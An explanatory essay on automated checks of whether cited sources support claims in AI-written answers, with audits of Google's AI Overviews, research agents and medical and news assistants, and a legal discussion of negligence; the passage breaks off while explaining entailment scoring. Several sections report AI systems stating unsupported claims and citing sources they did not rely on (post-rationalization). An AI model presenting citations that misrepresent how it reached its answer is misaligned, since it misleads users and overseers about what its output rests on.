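# Can automated source-support checking of AI answers serve as a duty of care?

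## What a source-support check does and what a duty of care requires

A source-support check is an automated test of whether the text offered as a source supports each claim in an AI-written answer. Search engines and chatbots answer many questions by fetching web pages and writing a short reply from them with links, but some of what they write isn't in those pages. A program called a checker tests each claim in turn, and the provider can then remove or mark the ones that fail.

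A duty of care is a legal obligation, drawn from the law of negligence, to take reasonable care not to harm others. It is relevant to AI answers because a wrong answer can harm someone who relies on it or someone it describes. *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) describes a German ruling of June 2026 that made Google liable for its AI search summaries. A provider in that position could cite a source-support check as a step it took to prevent the error, and the person suing could cite the lack of one as a step the provider failed to take.

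### From a question to an answer with links

Google describes two techniques behind its AI search answers in its guide for website owners. In query fan-out, the model turns the user's question into several related searches. For a question about a lawn full of weeds, these might include "best herbicides for lawns" and "how to prevent weeds in lawn". In retrieval-augmented generation, the model receives pages from the search index and writes from their contents. Links to supporting pages appear with the text. The result is a retrieval-grounded answer, which a system writes from documents it has just fetched.

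Google's developer documentation for its Gemini models describes the linking step in more detail. The model first decides whether a search would help. If so, it writes the queries, runs them, reads the results and composes a reply. The developer receives the reply with a record that links passages in it, identified by position, to web pages. In the documentation's example, about the winner of the 2024 European football championship, the sentence with the score is linked to one page and the sentence about Spain's record fourth title is linked to two. Readers still have to open a page to find out whether it supports the sentence linked to it.

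An unsupported claim is one that the source neither states nor implies, whether or not it is true. If the model answers without searching, there is no source to support its claims. If it searches, it may find pages on the right subject that don't contain the answer, and then fill the gap from its training. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein, 2026) accordingly treats topical relevance and support as separate measurements.

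Writing brings errors of its own, such as a date from one page attached to an event from another. Having the right document in hand doesn't prevent them. Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, cite a leaderboard of document summaries on which the newest models from four leading companies had hallucination rates of 6.5 to 19.2 percent in October 2026. (Hobbs and Hinson sell a checker, which is worth bearing in mind whenever their numbers come up.)

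A system can retrieve a good passage and cite it for something it doesn't support, as Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *GANDR*, their work on legal answers. A model may also start with a claim and find a citation to fit it afterwards. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this post-rationalization, and in their experiment up to 57% of citations did not reflect genuine reliance on the cited document. A source-support check can't detect this and isn't meant to, because it passes any claim that the cited text supports, however the model arrived at it.

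Google's stated aim for AI Overviews, the summaries in its search results, is very close to what a source-support check tests. Google's *How AI Overviews in Search Work*, an internal explainer that became a court exhibit, describes them as "built to only surface information that is backed up by top web results". Google's public help page, *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, warns that they "can and will make mistakes" and asks users to click the links and look elsewhere too, which leaves part of the checking to the reader. Schneier and Sanders report that tests earlier in 2026 found mistakes about 10% of the time.

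### Support is not truth

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) offers a test of whether a source supports a claim, and applying it takes no special training. A source P supports a claim s if an ordinary listener would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, to the sentence "According to P, s". Suppose P is a paragraph giving George Harrison's birth date, 25 February 1943, and the release date of his first solo album, November 1968. The claim that he was 25 when the album came out passes, even though his age isn't in the paragraph, because the listener can work it out from the two dates.

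The test needs a claim that makes sense by itself. "He was 25 years old" can't be tested until someone works out from the conversation who "he" is and what time the claim refers to. People can also disagree about how much the listener may know or assume beforehand. Rashkin and colleagues give the example of adding three film lengths to get 558 minutes for the whole *Lord of the Rings* trilogy. The sum is easy, but the listener also has to know that those three films make up the trilogy and assume that every figure refers to the theatrical version.

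Many checkers use a stricter standard called entailment, which means that a reader who accepts the source text must also accept the claim. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG*, the manual for a checker that Google sells to other businesses, requires the source to entail the whole claim. The claim "Google was founded by Larry Page and Sergey Brin in 1975" therefore fails outright because the year is wrong, even though the names are right.

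Neither standard requires the source to be correct. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately avoid judging factuality and leave source quality to other measures. A statement can therefore be true or false whether or not its source supports it, which gives four cases. The examples below use a hypothetical case in which an AI system has fetched and cited a newspaper article about a shop called Hall's Bakery. According to the article, the shop closes on Mondays and its rye loaf contains no wheat. The article doesn't mention parking or nuts.

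| Case | Claim in the AI answer | The facts | Can the check catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported and true | "Hall's closes on Mondays." | It does. | There is nothing to catch. |
| Supported and false | "Hall's rye loaf contains no wheat." | The reporter got it wrong. The loaf contains wheat flour. | No. The claim matches its source. |
| Unsupported and true | "Hall's has a car park." | It does. | Yes, although the claim is true. |
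| Unsupported and false | "Hall's loaves contain no nuts." | Several contain ground almonds. | Yes. |

Two of these claims could put a customer in hospital, but the check can stop only the one about nuts. Even a perfect checker would pass the one about wheat, because the error is in the newspaper. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026), a paper on small research agents, scores how well each claim is supported by whatever source the agent chose to cite, and notes that a naive system can score well while citing the wrong sources.

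Ding and colleagues note that an answer can be correct even when its citations don't support it. A checker that flags such a claim is working correctly, but the user may still lose a useful fact. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on what the provider does with flagged claims. Deleting them all would lose more true statements than marking them "not in the source".

### Two ways for a checker to err

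Checkers make two kinds of error. The false acceptance rate is the share of unsupported claims that a checker passes, and the false rejection rate is the share of supported claims that it flags. Both rates measure only whether the checker judged support correctly, so passing the wheat claim doesn't count as a false acceptance, and flagging the car park claim doesn't count as a false rejection. A checker with a published error rate of zero would still pass the wheat claim.

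These names need defining because papers disagree about which outcome counts as "positive". Hobbs and Hinson count a supported claim as positive, so their false positives are unsupported claims that passed the check. Qian and colleagues look for claims that need attention, so their false positives are sound claims that their system flagged. In *Towards Lighter and Robust Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025), a false positive is a mistake in the answer itself, a statement that the reference text doesn't directly support. False positive rates from the three papers would therefore measure different things.

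Hobbs and Hinson's system accepts 81.9% of supported claims and flags 77.2% of unsupported ones, averaged over eleven datasets, so its false rejection rate is 18.1% and its false acceptance rate is 22.8%. Qian and colleagues tested their system against two law-trained annotators and report a recall of 0.88, meaning that it flagged 88% of the under-supported claims and missed 12%. Their precision of 0.80 means that the annotators considered one in five flagged claims adequately supported. It doesn't directly measure the false rejection rate, which is the share of adequately supported claims that were flagged.

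The difference matters most when unsupported claims are rare. If 100 of 1,000 claims are unsupported, and a checker misjudges 20% of the supported claims and 20% of the unsupported ones, it catches 80 unsupported claims and misses 20. It also flags 180 supported claims, so more than two thirds of its 260 flags are wrong even though it is 80% accurate.

Many checkers return a score and pass claims that score above a threshold, which a provider can adjust. Google Cloud's checker has a citation threshold between 0 and 1, set to 0.6 by default. With a higher threshold, the system needs stronger evidence to attach a source to a claim. A stricter threshold generally reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections, and no setting eliminates both.

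Source-support checks can also miss claims that the source never mentions more often than claims it contradicts. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026), which tested language models on claims about court decisions, reports a separate "False Entailment Rate" for each kind. One model, glm-4.7, accepted 1.18% of the claims that the decision contradicted and 9.55% of those that were absent from it. Similarly, *JuryProbe* (2026) tested a panel of models that had the reference text in front of them. The panel accepted all 300 sound claims, but it also accepted 42 of 300 claims corrupted with additions that the reference didn't mention, a false acceptance rate of 14%. The claim about nuts in the bakery example is also one that the source doesn't mention.

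### What negligence asks

Suppose a customer with a nut allergy reads the AI answer, eats a loaf from Hall's and falls ill. The rules on whether she can recover anything from the provider vary by country. English law is a convenient guide because the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers, recently examined the problem in *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement on unintended AI harm. *AI liability*, a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, reports the Taskforce's view that existing law can deal with such harm, with negligence as the main framework where no contract settles the matter. It remains to be seen how English courts will decide.

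Negligence is a chain, and the customer has to prove every link.

She must first show that the provider owed her a **duty of care**, meaning an obligation to be careful. According to A&O Shearman, the developer of a narrowly targeted tool may owe one if it knew, or should have known, that errors were likely, hard for users to spot and harmful. The maker of a general-purpose model is less likely to owe one for uses it could not foresee. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement on liability*, a claim for purely financial loss also requires a special relationship in which one side has assumed responsibility to the other. If the AI answer had wrongly stated that Hall's had closed permanently, a claim for the bakery's lost sales would have to meet that extra requirement.

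The next element is the **standard of care**, which is what a reasonable person in the provider's position would have done. It changes with technology and common practice. **Breach** means falling short of that standard. A false sentence in an AI answer does not by itself prove a breach. As Slaughter and May summarize the Taskforce's approach to chatbot errors, the focus should be on the careless acts that allowed the output, such as decisions in design, testing and deployment. Whether to run a source-support check, and at what threshold, is one of those decisions.

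**Causation** means that the customer would have stayed well "but for" the provider's carelessness. If the carelessness was leaving out the check, the result differs for the two dangerous claims in the table. A working checker would probably have flagged the line about nuts, but it would have passed the line about wheat. A customer with a wheat allergy therefore can't blame her illness on the missing check, however careless the omission was. She would have to find some other failing, perhaps in how the provider chose its sources.

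Last, there must be a **loss** of a sufficiently foreseeable kind. A company that tells users its summaries "can and will make mistakes" would struggle to argue that mistakes were unforeseeable, though a particular injury might still be.

### Liability without fault

A provider that took reasonable care is therefore not negligent, even if its answer was false and someone got hurt. Without negligence or a promise of a particular result, losses "usually lie where they fall", in the words of CMS's *UKJT consultation*, meaning that the person who suffered them bears them.

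Some liability doesn't depend on fault, so taking care is no defence. The main form is called strict liability. Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, the producer of a defective product can be liable for death, personal injury or damage to private property without proof of carelessness. A&O Shearman notes that the Act will generally cover AI only as part of a physical product, not software or a service supplied alone, so an answer on a search page would normally fall outside it. Outside product liability, the firm gives the example of a hospital trust that uses a third party's diagnostic AI. The trust could be liable to a patient for a fault in the tool even after taking all reasonable steps, because the law does not let it transfer its duty to the patient to someone else.

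Under a rule of this kind, a source-support check can still save a provider money by reducing the number of harmful answers, but it is no defence. The provider's precautions matter legally only under a rule based on fault. The two questions under such a rule are whether the check works well enough for running it to count as taking care, and whether leaving it out could count as carelessness.

A provider may breach a duty of care by not running a source-support check, even if running one would not be enough to meet that duty. Similarly, a landlord may be careless not to fit a smoke alarm, because alarms are cheap and sometimes save lives, even though an alarm does nothing to fix dangerous wiring. A checker that passes a fifth of unsupported claims, and every false claim that its source supports, would be weak evidence of care if the provider had done nothing else. But it would stop four in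 five unsupported claims, so a provider that skipped it would need a good reason, such as another safeguard that works as well or a cost out of proportion to the harm. The provider could hardly argue that no such tool exists, since Google Cloud sells one designed to answer in under half a second.

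## How often AI answers go beyond their cited sources

The usefulness of a source-support check depends on how many unsupported claims AI answers contain. Researchers have checked search summaries, long research reports, medical answers and news answers, and found that from about one in ten to more than half of the claims were unsupported. Much of this variation comes from differences in how they counted.

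*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023) reports human ratings of answers from four early AI search engines on two measures. Citation recall is the share of statements that the citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement beside them. Bing Chat had a precision of 89.5% but a recall of only 58.7%, so about two in five statements lacked full support. The products have changed a great deal since then, but counting good links instead of supported statements can still overstate how well a product's answers are supported.

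### The Oumi audit of Google's AI Overviews

The New York Times asked Oumi, an AI startup, to test Google's search summaries. The Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a syndicated copy of the Times article, gives the main results. Oumi ran 4,326 searches in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google upgraded the summaries from its Gemini 2 model to Gemini 3. The questions came from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions with known answers that OpenAI built to test models.

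The overviews' accuracy rose from 85% in October to 91% in February, but the share of correct answers that the linked pages didn't fully support also rose, from 37% to 56%. These figures imply that the share of overviews that were both correct and fully supported fell from about 54% to about 40%.

An answer can count as correct here and still contain a false statement. Oumi judged correctness only on the question asked, but support on every claim in the overview. In an example from the Times analysis, cited in Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews*, an overview gave the right age at death for Dick Drago but the wrong date of death.

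The procedure was almost entirely automatic. For each question, software ran a Google search, expanded the overview and took a screenshot, which a text-recognition model turned into text. The software then opened the cited pages and extracted the passages that Google's links pointed to. Oumi used GPT-5 to judge whether the answer was correct, and HallOumi++, a checker it had built but not released, to judge whether the passages supported each sentence. People checked a small sample of both models' judgments, and Oumi used the error rates from that sample to adjust its estimates.

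So an automated source-support check produced the 56%, and the company that made the checker also sells a platform for building models like it. That doesn't make the number wrong, but the hand-checking has to carry a lot of weight, and there wasn't much of it. On 25 accurate overviews, Oumi reports no false positives and about 3% false negatives, without defining either term. (Since 3% of 25 overviews is less than one overview, it must have counted individual claims.)

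A checker's small errors on individual claims add up when an answer passes only if every claim in it is judged supported. If a checker wrongly flags 3% of supported claims and its mistakes are independent, it will flag at least one claim in about 26% of fully supported ten-claim answers. A statistical correction can remove this effect, but its precision is limited by how well the error rate can be estimated from the 25 overviews.

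An outside study, *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), compared the public version of HallOumi with human coders on 100 statements from AI Overviews. HallOumi and the coders agreed on 81. In 16 of the 19 disagreements, the coders judged that the source supported the statement, but HallOumi marked it as unsupported. HallOumi++ is a later model and may be better, but if it is similarly strict, the 56% figure is too high.

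The choice of source text could also inflate the figure. Oumi assumed that Gemini had worked from the linked passages, page titles and URLs. If the support for a claim was elsewhere on the same page, the claim would probably have failed the check, even though a reader who clicked through could have found that support. Oumi also left out every search whose citations it couldn't trace to exact passages, and its account doesn't give the number of searches that remained.

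That account is also inconsistent about which model judged correctness, naming GPT-5 at first and GPT-4 later. Its headline gives the share of untrustworthy overviews as 50%, but its own figure of 39% trustworthy implies 61%.

Google spokesperson Ned Adriance told the Times that the study had "serious holes" because SimpleQA contains wrong answers and doesn't reflect what people search for. Oumi replied that Gemini models score within about 3% of each other on SimpleQA and on the fact-checked version that Google prefers. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* adds that SimpleQA consists of questions that at least one AI model had failed in screening, and that OpenAI designed it for models without internet access.

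Errors in the answer key affect the accuracy figure much more than the support figure, because a checker can compare a sentence with a web page without using the key. The key still decides which answers enter the "correct" group, however. The complaint about unrealistic questions applies to both figures. But the questions were the same in October and February, so neither objection easily explains the jump from 37% to 56%. A change in how Google picks the passages to link might explain it.

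### Two other measurements of AI Overviews

In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 queries from Google's lists of trending searches over 40 days from 13 March 2026. Overviews appeared for 13.7% of them. The researchers split these overviews into 98,020 claims and checked each against its cited pages. They found 11.0% of the claims unsupported, compared with Oumi's figure of 33% for individual claims.

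Of those claims, the cited pages contradicted 4.1% of the total and didn't address another 7.0%. Even these figures may be slightly too high, since Xu and colleagues could compare claims only with the text their software retrieved. Trending queries are probably also easy to find sources for, because a subject in the news usually has plenty of fresh pages about exactly that subject, whereas a SimpleQA question may depend on a detail that few pages mention.

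Results were much worse for health questions. In September 2026, Agnoli and colleagues sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations. The questions had a median length of 31 words, longer than ordinary searches. Overviews appeared for 96.4% of them. After correcting for HallOumi's errors, the researchers estimated that 43.3% of cited statements were not supported by the cited pages. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview included advice to keep the child awake, which did not appear in any of the cited pages.

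A further 20.8% of all statements were factual claims with no citation. A checker that compares claims with their cited pages cannot check these, so the provider has to decide whether a missing citation counts as a failure. That decision would matter most for high-risk questions, where mistakes are most dangerous. Overviews had no citations for 17.6% of these questions, compared with 6.4% of low-risk ones.

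Agnoli and colleagues also graded the overviews against criteria that physicians had written for each question. Where the physicians had listed a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, 22.2% of the overviews contained it. An overview's accuracy was unrelated to how well its sources supported it. This is discouraging for the use of source-support checks as a safety measure, but it isn't decisive, because the finding comes from comparing different overviews and doesn't show what would happen if a checker removed the unsupported claims from an overview.

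### Research agents

A deep research agent runs many searches and writes a long report with citations. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models in this role on 130 research questions. Their software extracted each sentence with its citation, fetched the cited page and checked whether the link worked, whether the page was on the right topic, and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. A language model made the last two checks.

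For the leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of the cited pages were on topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the sentences, depending on the model. Someone who clicks a link and only glances at the page will therefore usually think the citation is sound, even though the page often doesn't support the sentence.

Onweller and colleagues then varied how much research the agent could do, limiting it to between 2 and 150 tool calls (uses of an outside tool, such as a web search). Source support fell as the limit rose.

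| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4: sentences supported | Claude Opus 4.6: sentences supported |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The paper summarizes this as an average drop of about 42%. The figure is actually in percentage points, since it is the mean of a 62-point fall and a 22-point fall, and neither model's fall was close to that average. More than half of GPT-5.4's decline came between 2 and 10 calls, which is too few to count as deep research. Onweller and colleagues suggest that models mix up facts when combining many sources. The links stayed on topic throughout, which fits that explanation.

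The software's counting rule may have contributed to the decline. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, the software applies it to all the preceding uncited sentences. This is a reasonable reading of how models cite, but the software will sometimes check a sentence against a page that the model didn't use for it. If deeper research produces longer passages for each link, the rule would exaggerate the decline.

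The measured level of support also depends on the judge. Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) found in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* that judges with similar overall scores differ substantially in how often they accept bad citations or reject good ones. A different judge might have raised or lowered every number in the table, but it would be less likely to turn the decline into a rise.

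### Medical and news answers

SourceCheckup is an automated test of medical citations, described in *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024) and in a version published in *Nature Communications* in 2025. In the 2024 paper's prompts, a language model writes a question from a medical text, and the model under test answers in two or three sentences, giving web addresses for every medical fact. SourceCheckup then divides the answer into separate facts and marks each one "found" or "not found" in its source. According to *When fluency outpaces provenance*, the results showed that valid links did not guarantee that the sources fully supported an answer, even when the model could retrieve documents.

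Xu and colleagues cite a 2025 evaluation, apparently this one, as finding that sources failed to fully support 50% to 90% of statements. That range looks more like a share of whole answers, because researchers usually call an answer "fully supported" when every statement in it passes. The two readings differ enough that the range shouldn't be repeated until someone checks which is correct. The answers tested also don't closely resemble those from current search products. Only one of SourceCheckup's two prompts for generating answers tells the model to search the web, so models given the other prompt may have had to produce web addresses from memory.

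*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the largest study of AI answers about news, used human raters. The European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, produced it with the BBC. In it, 271 journalists from 22 broadcasters rated 2,709 answers that the broadcasters had collected in May and June 2025 from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The journalists found a significant problem of some kind in 45% of answers and a significant sourcing problem in 31%.

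The 31% figure, often cited in discussions of unsupported claims, covers a broader range of sourcing problems, including answers with no links. Gemini gave no link to any specific page in 42% of its answers. It had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini, the raw counts give an overall rate of 18%.

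The wording of the study's questions may have made Gemini look worse. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, and the EBU suspects that Gemini responded by naming the broadcaster without linking to it. The broadcasters also have a stake in the result, since they compete with the assistants for readers.

Some unsupported claims fall outside the sourcing category, including one that the EBU discusses under missing context. ChatGPT wrote that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024. According to the source, researchers had recorded 219 events but studied only 29, and climate change had intensified 25 of those 29. ChatGPT's sentence is badly misleading even though both of its numbers appear in the source.

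The companion guide, the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), lists 14 kinds of sourcing fault, only one of which is a source that doesn't contain or support the claim. It also gives an example of a wrong answer that its source did support. Copilot said NATO had 30 members and left out Sweden, accurately citing a 2023 news story that was out of date. A source-support check would have passed that claim, just as it would pass the one about wheat in the bakery example.

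These results are now old for a product that changes so quickly. The share of the BBC's answers with significant problems had already fallen from 51% in its first round, in December 2024, to 37% in this one. The trade press was still relying on the 2025 figures in July 2026, for instance in Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). This may be partly because human rating is slow. Journalists told the EBU that a single answer could take several hours to check.

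### Why there is no single base rate

The base rate is the share of claims that are unsupported before any check runs. The percentages in the studies can't be combined into one base rate because they are shares of different things.

| Study | Questions | What the percentage counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Trending searches | Claims that the cited pages don't support | 11% |
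| Oumi | Hard factual questions | Claims that the linked passages don't support | 33% |
| Oumi | Hard factual questions | Correct answers without full support | 56% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Health questions | Cited statements that the cited pages don't support | 43% |
| Onweller and colleagues | Research questions | Cited sentences that the cited page doesn't support | 23% to 76%, by model |
| EBU | News questions | Answers with a significant sourcing problem | 31% |

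The same product can have a much higher failure rate when measured by answer rather than by claim. If 11% of claims are unsupported and these are spread randomly, about 69% of ten-claim answers will contain at least one. In practice, unsupported claims probably cluster in bad answers, which would lower the 69%, but the share of answers with at least one would still be well above 11%.

The strictness of the rating affects the reported rate about as much. The EBU's journalists could rate a sourcing problem as significant, meaning that it materially affected the answer's sourcing, or as minor. Including the minor problems from the raw counts raises the rate from 31% to 56%. An automated checker with only two verdicts needs a threshold for what counts as a problem, and a provider can change its reported rate by moving that threshold, even if the answers stay the same.

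The measured rate might vary even when the method stays the same. Google's system can write a new overview each time someone repeats a search, and according to the Miami Herald article, two attempts seconds apart may produce one accurate answer and one inaccurate one. Model upgrades also change the rate, and Oumi's two rounds suggest they can make it worse.

This uncertainty makes it hard to know how many of a checker's flags will be wrong. For the 80%-accurate checker in the earlier example, about two thirds of flags would be wrong at the 11% rate that Xu and colleagues found, but only about a quarter at the 43% rate for health questions. Deleting every flagged claim might therefore be sensible for medical answers but wasteful for celebrity news, even with the same software.

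A provider would need to know how often its own product's answers to its users' questions go beyond their cited sources. The provider has the real queries and the retrieved text, while outside researchers have to choose questions and guess what the model read. Google's objection that SimpleQA doesn't reflect what people search for may well be right, and only Google could replace it with a representative sample.

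## How a checker works, from splitting the answer to the verdict

A checker splits an AI answer into claims, finds the text offered as the source for each claim, scores how well the text supports the claim, and combines the scores into a verdict. Each step can go wrong, and an early mistake usually carries through to the verdict. The invented example below illustrates each step. Someone asks whether Eastgate Pool has reopened and whether children have to pay, and an AI system replies with four sentences and links to two pages.

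| No. | Sentence in the AI answer | Linked pages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Eastgate Pool reopened in March 2025 after a refit that cost £2 million more than planned. | A and B |
| 2 | It had 90,000 visitors that year and has a new café. | B |
| 3 | Children under 16 swim free there if they live in the borough. | A and B |
| 4 | Enjoy your swim! | None |

Page A is the council's page about the pool: "Eastgate Pool reopened in March 2025 after a refit with a budget of £9 million. Children under 16 who live in the borough swim free." Page B is a local newspaper article: "The refit of Eastgate Pool cost £11 million. The pool had 90,000 visitors in 2025." Neither page mentions a café.

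### Splitting the answer into claims

Page B supports only half of the second sentence, so splitting the sentence lets a checker pass the number of visitors and flag the café. Mixtures like this are common. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) had people break biographies written by ChatGPT into individual facts. The sentences contained an average of 4.4 facts each, and 40% of them mixed supported facts with unsupported ones.

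A language model usually does the splitting. Given the pool answer, it might return this list:

- Eastgate Pool reopened in March 2025 after a refit.
- The refit cost £2 million more than planned.
- It had 90,000 visitors that year.
- It has a new café.
- Children under 16 swim free there if they live in the borough.
- Enjoy your swim!

The claim about children is the easiest to split badly. A splitter that cuts as finely as possible might turn it into "Children under 16 swim free there" and "The children live in the borough". Page A doesn't offer free swimming to every child, so the checker would flag a correct sentence. The same split can also hide an error. If the council let all children swim free and the answer wrongly limited the offer to residents, the shortened claim would pass and the error would stay in the answer.

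*TriQua* (2026) deals with this by keeping qualifiers, such as "if they live in the borough", attached to the basic fact. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) still breaks a claim into who, what, when, where, why and how, but then scores the retrieved passages against the whole original claim.

It's also unclear where splitting should stop. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) point out that a sentence about plastic bag bans in California and New York can be split into one claim per state, but a splitter could keep going down to "California exists". Such trivial claims nearly always pass, so they raise the share of supported claims without improving the answer.

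The choice of splitter matters a lot. Metropolitansky and Larson ran four splitting methods on answers from Microsoft's Copilot and got between 7,420 and 27,717 claims, depending on the method. About 11% of the claims from the method that produced the most didn't follow from the answers, so a checker would have been testing statements that Copilot never made.

A language model may also correct a mistake while copying it. If the answer gave the reopening date as March 2052, the splitter might write 2025, and the checker would then pass the claim even though the user still sees the wrong date. The prompt in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) therefore requires the model to copy each claim exactly, however implausible it looks. The same system allows at most four claims per sentence and ten in total. That is enough for the pool answer, but the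 ChatGPT biographies contained about 35 facts each, so most of those facts would go unchecked.

Some checkers skip the splitting. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced a small purpose-built checker of the same name, found that splitting sentences first barely changed GPT-4's accuracy as a checker and made the paper's own best model slightly less accurate, at two to four times the cost. But a provider that wants to delete the claim about the café and keep the one about the visitors still needs to know which part of the sentence failed the check.

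### Restoring context and skipping what needs no check

The checker next makes each claim understandable by itself, for example by rewriting "It had 90,000 visitors that year" as "Eastgate Pool had 90,000 visitors in 2025". *CREDENCE* (2026) does part of this with fixed rules, for instance replacing "He" with "Albert Einstein" in a claim about his Nobel Prize. TriQua checks for leftover problems by having a language model read the claim without the rest of the answer and pick out any words that need outside context.

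If the rewrite puts the wrong year into the claim, the checker will flag a correct statement. Leaving out too much context can be worse, because the checker may accept the claim based on evidence about something else. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a sentence describing "Miller" as the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies. If it were shortened to "Miller has been described as an architect", the checker could accept a page about a John Miller who designs buildings as support.

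Sometimes the context doesn't settle what a sentence means. Metropolitansky and Larson's method, Claimify, asks a language model whether readers would probably agree on one interpretation. If not, Claimify labels the sentence "Cannot be disambiguated" and drops it, including any clear parts. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) has a similar outcome, "Cannot be decontextualized". A provider then has to decide what to do with a sentence that its checker couldn't interpret and that its users may well be unable to interpret either.

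A checker should skip sentences that make no factual claim, such as "Enjoy your swim!", but not every sentence is so easy to classify. Three people labelled Copilot's sentences for Metropolitansky and Larson. Their agreement score, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.44 to 0.72 after practice. Claimify skipped about 6% of the sentences they labelled as containing a factual claim, and another method, VeriScore, skipped about 32%.

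A skipped claim reaches the user unchecked, and it isn't counted in a false acceptance rate measured only on the claims the checker scored. Advice is particularly at risk of being skipped. Metropolitansky and Larson treat recommendations as unverifiable, so a splitter that used their definition could skip "Keep the child awake", the unsupported advice in the AI Overview about a child's bumped head.

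### Finding the source text

Five claims remain, and each takes over the links of the sentence it came from.

| Claim | Text after splitting and restoring context | Pages to check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Eastgate Pool reopened in March 2025 after a refit. | A and B |
| 2 | The refit of Eastgate Pool cost £2 million more than planned. | A and B |
| 3 | Eastgate Pool had 90,000 visitors in 2025. | B |
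| 4 | Eastgate Pool has a new café. | B |
| 5 | Children under 16 swim free at Eastgate Pool if they live in the borough. | A and B |

Onweller and colleagues do the pairing with an ordinary program that reads the answer's formatting and recognizes footnotes, inline links and ranges such as "1–3". *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) has a language model do it and instructs the model to copy every web address exactly. One wrong character could send the checker to the wrong page or to none.

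The checker now needs the text of the pages. A provider that runs the check while writing the answer can reuse the text it just fetched, but anyone checking later has to fetch the pages again. If the newspaper has since put page B behind a paywall, claim 3 will probably fail even though nothing is wrong with it. The judge in *Beyond Single-shot Writing* returns "insufficient" both when it receives only a "page not found" message and when the page is readable but lacks the evidence.

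Pages can also change after the AI system writes its answer. Suppose the council ends free swimming in 2027 and edits page A. A check after the edit would flag claim 5, although the page supported it when the system wrote the answer. The provider could show this only if it had kept a copy of the original text.

Most web pages are much longer than A and B, so the checker has to choose which parts to read. The simplest method is to cut the page off at a fixed length. Onweller and colleagues cut pages to 5,000 characters, roughly 800 words, before judging whether they were on topic. If the newspaper gave the number of visitors in the last paragraph of a long article, a support check with that limit would flag claim 3.

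Another method is to divide the page into chunks, score the claim against each and keep the highest score. AlignScore, an older checker described in the MiniCheck paper, uses chunks of about 350 words, and MiniCheck's best model uses chunks of 500. This method covers the whole page, but the checker can't combine facts from different chunks.

A language model can also copy out the relevant passages. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), a program then confirms that each passage appears in the document character for character, which catches invented evidence. A second check tests whether the passages together support the claim as strongly as the model's verdict indicates. If the check's result differs from the verdict, the model has to try again, either by looking for better passages or by changing its verdict. Because the model can reach agreement just by changing its verdict, that agreement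 isn't independent confirmation.

A passage can be misleading without the rest of its page. If page A later stated that the free swimming offer ended in August, a checker that kept only the sentence about children would pass claim 5. *The Warrant Gap* calls evidence like the end date an "undercutter", but its method doesn't solve the problem.

*DeepFact* (2026) uses a more thorough checker. It reads the whole report for context, searches Google for documents, summarizes them, and then queries each document again with follow-up questions to recover details the summaries left out. But because the checker finds its own documents, a pass means only that some page supports the claim, which may not be the page the answer cited.

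Claim 2 needs both pages, since page A has the £9 million budget and page B has the £11 million cost. MiniCheck scores each document separately and passes a claim if at least one supports it, so it would flag claim 2 unless someone joined the pages first. ALCE, a set of automatic tests for answers with links, joins the sources before checking them (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023, *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*). *Dr.Credit* (2026) uses the same prompt to check each source alone and all of them together. Joining is harder when the sources are long. ALCE uses 100-word passages, with at most three per sentence, whereas three web pages can easily run to thousands of words.

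### Entailment models

Once the checker has a claim and a passage, it has to score how well the passage supports the claim. The oldest of the three common methods is an entailment model, which researchers train on pairs of texts labeled entailed, contradicted or neutral, depending on how the first text bears on the second. Neutral means the passage neither establishes the claim nor rules it out.

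The model produces a raw score for each label, and a formula called softmax turns the three scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If the raw scores are z₁ for entailed, z₂ for contradicted and z₃ for neutral, then:

P(entailed) = exp(z₁) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃))

For claim 4 and page B, the raw scores might be 0 for entailed, 0 for contradicted and 4 for neutral, which would give probabilities of 2%, 2% and 96%. Neutral is the right verdict because the newspaper doesn't mention a café.

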